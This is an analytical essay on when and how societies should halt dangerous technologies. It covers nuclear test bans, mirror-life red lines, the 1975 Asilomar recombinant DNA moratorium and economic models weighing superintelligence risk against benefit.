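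A focal point is also easier to defend once it is set. If the limit is 40, a request to move it to 45 sounds modest, and so does the next request. If the limit is zero, the parties can see no obvious place to stop again once they leave it, so each has a reason not to take the first step. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about embryos that combine human and animal cells. They argue that if regulators ranked the permitted animals by intelligence, the regulators would have no good reason to stop at rats instead of pigs.

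Schelling's idea explains why people settle on a conspicuous limit, but that limit may be in the wrong place. Zero stands out even if a small amount would do no harm. The parties may therefore find it easiest to agree on a limit that is stricter than safety requires, or on one that is too close to the danger.

### Kurzweil's three levels

Kurzweil described his disagreement with Joy as one about "granularity", meaning how narrowly people should define what they give up. He considered three levels: all technology, as Kaczynski wanted; whole fields, such as nanotechnology; or only particular designs and activities.

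He called the first neither desirable nor feasible. He objected to the second because it would mean lost cures and could drive research underground. He also argued that anyone who gave up technological progress would be committing "economic suicide", because competitors would carry on.

The economic argument against stopping is strong for a country acting alone. If its competitors stop too, they all lose some growth, but none falls behind the others. The argument about going underground also applies to narrow bans, since a ban on one pathogen leaves that pathogen to people who ignore bans. But a narrow ban keeps thousands of legitimate researchers in the field, who can build defences and have a better chance of recognising forbidden work when they come across it.

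### The replicator guideline and the broadcast architecture

Kurzweil's main example of giving up a design came from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare for nanotechnology. In February 1999, it and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft guidelines for the field. One guideline asked nanotechnologists not to build artificial replicators (machines that copy themselves) that could replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A replicator that could work only in a vat of some manufactured chemical would still be acceptable.

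Kurzweil's other example was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions for replication. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, had worked on a design that would comply, called the broadcast architecture. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) contrasts it with earlier proposals, such as NASA's 1980 study of a self-copying factory on the Moon. Most of those designs kept a complete set of plans on board, as living things do.

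The broadcast architecture splits such a machine into a single central computer, which stores the plans, and a great number of tiny constructors, which have working parts but no plans. The computer is large enough for people to see and control. It sends out one simple instruction at a time, for example as pulses of pressure, and every constructor carries out each instruction as it arrives. The constructors build whatever the whole sequence describes. If it describes a constructor, each one builds another and their number doubles. The constructors stop when the signal stops, and one that escapes has no plan to follow.

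For this reason Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe", and they say it also makes the constructors smaller and simpler. They compare it to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins. But a cell carries its own DNA, so a bacterium or tumour cell that escapes takes the plans with it. Kurzweil therefore wrote that the broadcast architecture was impossible in biology. He hoped that engineers might eventually replace the DNA in cells with nanotechnology that received its codes from a secure server.

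A society that banned free-living replicators might give up very little. In the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, Drexler explains that tiny self-copying machines would be an inefficient and needlessly complicated way to manufacture things. He preferred a desktop factory with small tools fixed in place, where a removed part would do nothing. Kurzweil (2006) agreed that manufacturing did not need self-replication, but argued that such systems still contained hidden replication and that gray goo remained possible. If he was right, a society could obey the ban fully and still acquire most of the skills needed to break it.

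### Whether so narrow a line would have met Joy's worry

The guideline deals well with accidents. Joy feared that a replicator might escape from a laboratory and multiply, which a constructor without onboard plans cannot do. His larger fear was that a small group would deliberately use the new technologies to cause mass destruction. Such a group could build its own transmitter or put the plans back on board, and a professional guideline would not stop it. Compliance is also hard to check. Two replicators might look the same from outside, and an inspector would have to examine their workings to learn which could survive in a field or a river.

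It also does nothing about engineered disease, which both men expected to arrive first. Pathogens already replicate in nature, so biologists cannot give up replication and still study them. Besides design rules, Kurzweil wanted regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance, though he acknowledged that the surveillance would conflict with privacy. These other measures would have to provide most of the protection against a determined attacker.

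Joy would have needed them too, since keeping everyone from learning a whole field takes at least as much surveillance as banning one design. Banning the whole field would have kept people further from the danger, but it would have required giving up much more and would not have made secret work any easier to find.

### Nuclear test limits

Governments have had more practice at setting limits on nuclear tests than on almost any other dangerous activity. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban in 1958. Fallout had made testing unpopular, especially after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. All three governments said they wanted to end tests everywhere, but they could not agree on how to check for underground ones. An explosion in the air releases radioactive debris that drifts across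 borders, and an American aircraft had collected such debris from the first Soviet bomb in 1949. A small underground explosion may produce little detectable evidence except seismic waves, which scientists at the time could not reliably distinguish from an earthquake's.

The Americans therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. Neither number stood out as the right one, and the talks stalled. That summer the negotiators set underground tests aside, and in less than two weeks they agreed on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each government could watch for such tests from outside the others' territory, so they didn't have to agree on a number of inspections.

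The 1963 treaty worked fairly well against fallout but did very little to limit the arms race. The largest source of fallout stopped, although France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union each set off more nuclear explosions after the treaty than before it, and almost all of the later ones were underground.

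In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists could already detect much smaller explosions, so the limits of detection do not explain why they chose 150. The limit still let weapons designers test most of what they wanted. But an explosion near the limit was impossible to hide, so the two governments could start complying with it without inspectors.

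The two governments could not easily measure an explosion's yield from a distance, because instruments recorded only the strength of the seismic wave and scientists had to estimate the yield from that. In the 1980s American officials said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists replied that waves weaken more under Nevada than under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so a formula based on Nevada made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. The two governments had foreseen such disputes and had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. In 1988 each side let the other bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

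The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set the limit at zero, this time below what anyone could reliably detect. Its monitoring network of more than 300 stations was designed to detect an explosion of about a kiloton anywhere on Earth, and a far smaller one might escape notice. Some of the nuclear powers had wanted to allow very small explosions, but they disagreed widely about how small. American officials had considered a few pounds of TNT equivalent, Russia preferred about ten tons, and France wanted a hundred tons or more. In August 1995 both France and the United States came out for zero. As with the rule against gas, it was the one limit that none of them had to justify.

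A limit of zero was therefore easier to agree on than to police. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to it. Russia denied this, and very small explosions leave outsiders little evidence to tell who is right. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force. Even so, North Korea was the only country to test openly in the first quarter of this century.

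Technical progress has helped inspectors more than cheats, since better instruments made lower limits practical. But it has also weakened the limits. The 150-kiloton ceiling mattered less once missiles were accurate enough for designers to use smaller warheads. Countries with long records of testing can now check and modify their weapons by computer simulation, so a test ban restricts them less than it restricts a newcomer.

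### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed components. A mirror cell would use the opposite form of each. Its molecules should work normally with one another but would fit badly with those of ordinary life. Nobody has made such a cell, although as recently as 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to make one.

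In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had long wanted to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. They reasoned that immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape and might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It could still find food, because many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

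They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They also rejected a compromise that would allow mirror bacteria with built-in safeguards, such as dependence on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. Organisms can evolve to survive without the nutrient, laboratories have accidents, and once someone has made a safe version, another scientist could remove the safeguards fairly easily. The benefits would also be small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a mirror cell.

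The evidence for the danger is still weak on some points. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but that it is less certain whether the bacteria would evade immune defences. Some researchers point out that the sugars that immune systems use to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones already vary in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has called for laboratory experiments on the question, which would not require making a mirror organism.

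### Which step to forbid

A ban on creating a mirror organism doesn't settle how close researchers may come to creating one. Chemists already make mirror proteins and short stretches of mirror DNA, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make them useful as longer-lasting drugs. Separately, biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts. Once they succeed, someone with a full set of mirror parts could use the same method to build a mirror cell.

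Two of the biologists who signed the warning, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, also belong to the group behind *Building Decision Points*. Evans and colleagues complained that the warning said little about which of these earlier stages to allow, so a cautious reader could take it to forbid much of biochemistry and a careless one could take it to permit everything up to the last trivial step. They suggested five possible stopping points, listed here from earliest to latest, and did not choose among them.

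| Step to forbid | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Making an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Stops work well before any mirror cell | Gives up research on proteins and drugs that has no mirror purpose |
| Making a mirror ribosome | Scientists would know at once that they had crossed it, and no mirror cell could live without one | Gives up an easier way to make mirror drugs |
| Enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or wall | Nothing counts as a cell without an enclosure | Very close to a finished cell, and people who had invested in the work would want to go on |
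| Making a mirror cell that can reproduce | Uncontrolled growth is the source of the danger | Few scientists would do all the work up to this point only to stop |
| Making a mirror cell that can live outside the laboratory | Allows the most research | Depends on safeguards that someone could remove |

Much of the argument since then has been about the mirror ribosome. At a workshop in September 2025, described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), Andrew Ellington suggested that it might be a red line. Biologists already use a mixture of purified parts, known as the PURE system, to make proteins outside cells. Ellington worried that a mirror version able to copy itself could go inside a membrane and become something like a living cell. Other participants thought that large technical obstacles might remain even then. Fady told Ireland that he would prefer nobody to make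 mirror ribosomes but could accept their use in cell-free manufacturing if nobody ever put one into a cell.

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, runs a laboratory that has been trying to make a mirror ribosome since 2016. His September 2025 comment in *Nature*, *Mirror of the unknown*, says the team was still years from a highly simplified version, which would produce only peptides and small proteins. Synthesising one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids had taken them nearly four years. Zhu thought a mirror ribosome would greatly speed up the search for new drugs. He agreed that forbidding dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, but he objected to hard limits on basic research when a mirror organism was so far off. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) reports that he and others consider a broad moratorium on early-stage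 work premature.

Adamala and colleagues had named some precursors in their manuscript. They recommended preventing anyone from producing a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They wanted no new restrictions on making other mirror molecules, and most research on synthetic cells to continue. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* also lists mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins among the technologies that could make mirror life possible.

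By February 2026, according to *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders had refused to support the creation of mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium. No major scientific body had imposed one. In March, *Mirror Life*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, proposed a global forum to define the red lines. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* was also preparing recommendations on where to draw them. In July, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that no group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism and that experts thought creating one would take another 10 to 30 years.

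### How the lines for mirror life compare

The finished organism makes an excellent focal point. "No mirror life" is as simple as "no gas", and even Zhu, who opposes early limits, does not defend crossing that line. This limit also separates danger from use unusually well, since mirror molecules are useful and a mirror bacterium would add little to their usefulness. Agreeing on an earlier limit is much harder, partly because a ribosome, a genome and a membrane are all distinct steps, and work could reasonably stop at any of them. Zhu's laboratory would lose its main project if work stopped at the ribosome.

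The ribosome is a better stopping point than an arbitrary length of protein or DNA, which chemists would soon want to extend, but it might not remain a meaningful one. Evans and colleagues write that work on every other mirror component could proceed without fear of it leading to a mirror cell, because a cell cannot live without a ribosome. But if chemists finish all the other components first, anyone who then makes a mirror ribosome would be very close to a living cell. Adamala and colleagues wanted several difficult, expensive and slow steps to remain between researchers and a mirror organism, and they recommended reviewing the rules regularly as new routes opened. That gives a wider margin, but the parties would have to keep renegotiating it.

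Mirror life compares worst with nuclear testing in how easily outsiders can observe it. Making a mirror ribosome produces no seismic waves that other countries could detect, so a laboratory could keep it secret. Adamala and colleagues suggested considering systems to monitor purchases of mirror-image building blocks for DNA and RNA, which would let outsiders track demand for them, at least until laboratories could make their own. Detecting the organism itself may also become possible. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a method that British researchers published in November 2026. They would add fluorescent probes to a sample and measure which way the emitted light twists, since mirror molecules should twist it in the opposite direction. They have not yet tested the method, and plan to start with ordinary cells. Even if it works, it would detect mirror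 organisms only after someone had made them.

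## When to stop, who decides and when to resume

A ban on mirror life would disrupt little today, because no laboratory has made a mirror organism and no company sells one. For the same reason, nobody has observed what such an organism would do. Waiting would bring better evidence, but it would also give more scientists and investors a reason to continue the work.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge of the University of Aston in England described this problem in 1980. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage that Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes. By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. Cities, for example, had already spread out to suit drivers before the smog from cars was obvious.

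The dilemma has proved less disabling than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds several kinds of success. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel and produces exhaust that chemists already understand. Regulators usually act late, as when millions of dirty cars are already on the road, but they tend to catch up. The article cites an estimate that tighter controls on American coal plants cut deaths caused by the plants from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. Nuclear power and aviation are harder to analyse, but a few competent organisations run them and can build in several layers of protection. The article also counts risks from research itself among the easier to manage.

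Regulators do worse when a technology causes harm by a new mechanism, when the harm depends on how people respond, or when the technology is a broad and vaguely defined capability. Advanced AI arguably fits all three descriptions. By the article's own account, catching up counts as success only if natural systems can absorb the harm without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma of control, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma and neglect the remedies. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could correct, keep several technical options open, and favour many small installations over a few very large ones. This advice counts against releasing anything that copies itself in the wild, since nobody could recall it. It also favours halts that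 can be reversed, since a halt may turn out to be a mistake.

Governments can also lose the ability to control a technology before it becomes entrenched. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that governments can enforce a ban now because advanced AI needs rare chips and enormous data centres. He expects better chips and algorithms to reduce these requirements until monitoring becomes impossible, perhaps within a few years. If he is right, governments that wait for proof of danger could find that a ban no longer works.

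### Acting before the evidence is in

Michael Dertouzos doubted that we can judge even cars, and he would have rejected the idea of deciding so early. He argued, in extracts reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, that people who cannot judge a fifty-year-old invention should not judge one that does not yet exist. In his column for MIT Technology Review, he called it arrogant to suppose that human logic can anticipate the effects of what we do.

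He was right that nobody can add up everything cars have done for society. But as Kurzweil's reply about pathogens suggested, people can recognise an extreme danger without such a total. Cars also did their damage gradually, so people had time to learn about them through use, and governments responded with seat belts, speed limits and unleaded petrol.

Waiting is more valuable when the possible harm is irreversible. A society that holds back can usually go ahead later, but it cannot take back a lethal organism once it has been released. This is a reason to act on incomplete evidence, as long as the possible harm is extreme and there is a credible account of how it would happen. Without the second condition, anyone could justify stopping any technology by imagining a disaster. "Confronting risks of mirror life" explained which immune defences might fail and why, so other biologists could check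 the reasoning.

Holding back is not fully reversible either, since people who die during the delay never get the benefit. But if Dertouzos is right that nobody can foresee what a technology will do, that applies to its benefits as well as its dangers, and nobody can count on the cures it is supposed to bring.

### The jet-engine comparison

When Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, published his treaty proposal in June 2026, the AI researcher Yann LeCun responded by comparing a ban on superintelligence to a ban on jet engines in 1920. LeCun had used versions of this comparison for years. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking the same about jets in 1930. "Turbo-jets were not invented yet in 1930," he said, in remarks that TechSpot quoted. In another version, set in 1920, he wrote that engineers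 would make AI safe by gradual refinement, as they had with cars and aeroplanes, and that mistakes might hurt some people but would not wipe out humanity.

Forbidding a technology takes less knowledge than making it safe. The argument that nobody can make a machine safe before there is a design to examine holds for jet engines in 1920. Frank Whittle applied for his jet patent in 1930 and first ran an engine in 1937, so no committee in 1920 could have written useful rules about turbine blades. A ban only requires people to recognise the technology when someone tries to build it, though even that is hard with superintelligence.

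The date in the comparison has also become doubtful. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the AI company Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. Miotti recounts that two months earlier the company had held back a model called Mythos from wide release because it was so good at cyberattacks. Although LeCun has long doubted that language models will lead to human-level AI, engineers now have powerful systems to study, so the present looks more like 1937 than 1920.

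LeCun's other argument, about gradual refinement, depends on people surviving the early mistakes. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight and killed 56 people. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, tested another Comet in a water tank until its cabin burst, and traced the cause to metal fatigue. Later airliners were safer as a result. The Comet is a fair model for AI failures that kill dozens of people or cost billions of dollars, but not for the kind Miotti's proposal was about, which would leave nobody to investigate. LeCun assumes that AI cannot fail that badly, and the comparison with airliners gives no independent reason to believe it.

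### Weighing catastrophe against benefit

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) says a society faces a "great downside dilemma" when a technology would greatly improve human life if it worked but might destroy civilisation if it failed. Baum compares this to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone poor and dying of a treatable illness might play.

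His earliest example is the first atomic test, in July 1945. Some of the physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hughes recounts that one of them, Arthur Compton, said it would be better to lose the war to the Nazis than to accept a chance of three in a million or more. Hughes says the team had shown ignition to be impossible by the time of the test. Baum is less emphatic, and quotes the physicists' written report, which still called further work "highly desirable". Compton's limit assumed that the alternative was a Nazi victory, so the acceptable risk should have fallen when Germany surrendered, two months before the test.

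A simple rule captures this reasoning. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *L* what people would lose in one, and *B* the expected benefit of taking the step. Then:

forgo the step if *p* × *L* > *B*

The following numbers are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose a new technology would save 40 million lives, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. The expected gains and losses are equal when *p*, the probability of catastrophe, is 40 million divided by 8 billion, which is 0.5%, or one in 200. If a catastrophe would also prevent the births of many future people, bringing the total loss to 800 billion lives, the break-even probability falls to 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

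| Invented probability of catastrophe | Expected loss, counting people alive now | Expected loss, counting future people too | Decision, if the benefit is 40 million lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 8 billion | Forgo on either count |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 800 million | Go ahead for people alive now, forgo if future people count |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 8 million | Go ahead on either count |

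Counting future people can also favour building a dangerous technology. If the same technology also lowered the risk of extinction from other causes by 0.2 percentage points, it would save an expected 1.6 billion present and future lives, which would outweigh the 800 million in the middle row. The rule also favours building advanced AI in Baum's starker example, where AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone but humanity has a 60% chance of dying out without it.

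But the rule can also justify risking human extinction. Baum imagines a gamble that would either kill everyone or double the human population with no loss in quality of life. At even odds, the expected population is the same with or without the gamble, so under the rule a 51% chance of success would justify taking it. Many people would refuse, and not necessarily because they are confused. They may think losing everyone is worse than gaining the same number of people is good, and a simple sum of lives doesn't capture that difference.

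The rule also compares only two options, going ahead now and never going ahead. If a year of safety research would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, waiting would save an expected 8 million of the people now alive. If the delay caused only a million deaths, it would be worth waiting that year and then repeating the calculation.

### The costs of standing still

Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. Hughes argues that, over several decades, giving up technology might be more dangerous than continuing to develop it. He says biotechnology and nanotechnology might grow more food on less land, provide cleaner energy and help people cope with climate change, earthquakes and asteroids. Work on defences against biological weapons also helps against natural outbreaks such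 as SARS and avian flu.

Delay would harm some people more than others. A ten-year delay matters far more to an eighty-year-old than to a twenty-year-old. People without clean water or reliable electricity also have more to gain from growth than people who already live comfortably. Hughes notes that in negotiations over the Biological Weapons Convention, developing countries insisted that any stronger treaty should help them acquire biotechnology for peaceful uses. They would object in the same way to a halt chosen by countries that had already become rich.

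Only some of these deaths count against any particular halt. A ban on mirror bacteria would prevent almost no cures. For a halt on superintelligence, the deaths that count are those that superintelligence would have prevented but doctors with ordinary AI tools would not. Nobody knows that number. It might be very large, but it is certainly smaller than the total number of deaths.

Natural catastrophes are a fairly weak reason to hurry. Baum dates our species to about 200,000 years ago. If natural hazards had carried a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction each year, the odds of lasting that long would have been about one in 500 million. The true yearly risk is therefore probably much lower, and waiting a few decades for an asteroid defence would add little danger. Nuclear war and engineered disease are more urgent, and we have no comparably long record of surviving them.

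Baum also suggests ways to make dangerous technology less tempting. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions and relieving poverty would leave fewer people desperate enough to accept a great risk. He judges that cleaner energy, nuclear fusion and eventually space settlement could bring large benefits without threatening civilisation. A society that pursued these would lose less by giving up the dangerous options.

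### Models of how long to wait

The economist Charles Jones models the choice in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The working paper supposes that AI could raise growth to 10% a year, about five times the long-run American rate, but that each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption per person. A 1% risk therefore costs 6% of a year's consumption and brings a gain of 10%, so people should keep using AI. At a 2% risk the cost rises to 12%, so they should stop at once.

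As people grow richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra income, so eventually they should stop even at 1%. The stopping time depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, people in the model should run AI for 40 years. Consumption then rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction reaches about one in three. If the value of extra income falls faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total chance of extinction is 4%.

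In a second model, the risk comes all at once, when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that Jones finds worth accepting. The parameter γ measures how fast extra income loses its value, and "halved mortality" means AI doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and halved mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and halved mortality |
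|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much good wealth can do anyone. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, because it directly offsets the risk of death. As the future is given more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can exceed 90% if AI also halves mortality.

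Jones did not mean these as forecasts and calls the annual risks "completely made up". His model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Tom Houlden extended the model to include pauses, and reported in August 2025 that an error in his code had affected the results. In the corrected version, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

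Bostrom's paper is mainly about timing. He considers only people already alive and assumes that, without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he expects it to keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

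Next he allows people to wait while safety improves. The best delay, *t*, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch now. With a starting risk of 20%, it recommends no delay if safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year. It recommends about eight months if the yearly cut is 10%, two and a half years if it is 50%, and fifteen months if it is 90%. Slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary.

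In the 10% case, people would wait eight months and then still accept a nearly 19% chance that everyone dies. The model gives this result because an average person already faces a 2.5% chance of dying each year and stands to gain more than a thousand years of life.

In a more realistic version of his model, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a working system to test, so he often finds it best to build that system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full release. If tests can reveal danger, he recommends basing the launch date on the results instead of fixing it in advance. He also concedes that if doctors were about to cut age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence, waiting 50 years might make sense, because most people would live to see the launch. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

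*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, and this omission matters most. In the online version, Bostrom says that he set that analysis aside for later work that "might never get done". His earlier research suggested that very long delays could be justified for the sake of future people. For someone concerned only with humanity's survival, deaths from ageing do not count, so another year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that year's risk of extinction from everything else. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the paper does not support any particular policy.

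### Who should decide

These models give such different answers largely because they are based on different value judgements, such as how much extra wealth is worth and whether future people count. A biologist or programmer may know more than anyone else about how likely a disaster is, but has no special authority on how much risk other people should accept.

| Decider | Knowledge | Interest | Legitimacy |
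|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Often the first to see a danger | Want to continue their research | Nobody elected them |
| Companies | Know their unreleased products best | Profit, and advantage over rivals | Answer mainly to their owners |
| Legislatures | Depend on outside experts | Local jobs, security and re-election | Strong at home, none abroad |
| Treaty bodies | Can collect expertise from many countries | Members pursue national advantage | Wide, though some members are not democracies |
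| The public | Little technical knowledge | Bears the risk and receives much of the benefit | Strongest, but hard to consult across borders |

Companies' interests can be hard to judge. In June 2026, Anthropic issued a warning and called for the leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University pointed out that a few days earlier the company had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation close to $1 trillion. A pause might protect a company that is already ahead, but a warning that hurts sales can also be sincere. Outsiders cannot tell the company's motive from the timing alone, so they have good reason to ask for evidence they can check themselves.

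Fortune (2025) reported American polling conducted alongside the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. Only 5% of adults supported unregulated development of advanced AI, and 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable. This is useful evidence about what Americans want, but the question did not mention the possible downsides of delay, and Americans alone cannot authorise a decision that affects everyone. No poll can include people who are not yet born, who on some views have the most at stake.

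Technical experts could estimate the danger while elected governments decide how much of it to accept, ideally together by treaty. Experts would still influence that decision, since they choose which dangers to examine. Scientists may also have to call the first halt themselves, before anyone else understands the danger, as biologists did in 1974.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier way to move genes into bacteria. Scientists at a conference that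 summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy set up a committee led by Berg.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues also urged scientists to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. The rest of molecular biology continued. In the terms used here, the letter called for a moratorium on specified activities within a field. The exit condition was that scientists either evaluate the hazards better or find adequate ways to prevent such molecules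 from spreading.

About 140 scientists from more than a dozen countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They argued for three and a half days and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and laboratories with lower air pressure inside than out. Others were biological and relied on bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. They still wanted to put off a few experiments, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

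In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research on recombinant DNA, issued rules with four levels of physical containment. It relaxed them repeatedly over the next few years as evidence of safety accumulated. By 1982 bacteria carrying a human gene were producing insulin for diabetics.

As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, and nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the work. This record does not show whether the moratorium was necessary. The precautions may have prevented an accident, or there may never have been much danger, as Watson later came to believe. Either way, the halt caused little disruption. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, no industry yet depended on them, and most scientists lost only months of work. The scientists acted at a stage when Collingridge would have said change was still easy.

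The most lasting criticism was about who took part. Most of the participants were molecular biologists, and many wanted to do the experiments they were judging. A few lawyers spoke, and journalists attended, but hardly anyone represented the public. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for a role for people who would face the risk first, such as technicians and cleaners. Later that year Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

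The Asilomar meeting had a narrow agenda as well as a narrow membership. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings to concentrate on laboratory safety, which probably made agreement possible. But while Soviet scientists attended, their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, and the Asilomar rules did nothing to address that.

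The public did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board of residents with no stake in the research, including a nun and a heating-oil dealer. After hearing evidence for several months, the board concluded that the work could go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in early 1977. The board reached much the same answer as the scientists at Asilomar, which suggests that ordinary citizens can handle a technical dispute if they have enough time. The board also gave the decision a legitimacy that the scientists could not.

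### When a halt should end

The halt called for in the 1974 letter was relatively easy to lift because the people who had called for it wanted to resume and could do the necessary research without breaking it, two conditions that other halts don't always meet.

The simplest condition for resuming work is a date. Everyone can tell when it arrives, but the danger may not have passed by then. Another is evidence that the work is safe, which addresses the concern directly but needs somebody to judge it. The parties could also require particular safeguards, such as the weakened bacteria required for some recombinant DNA experiments, or the consent of a legislature or the public. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence lists both scientific agreement on safety and public support as conditions.

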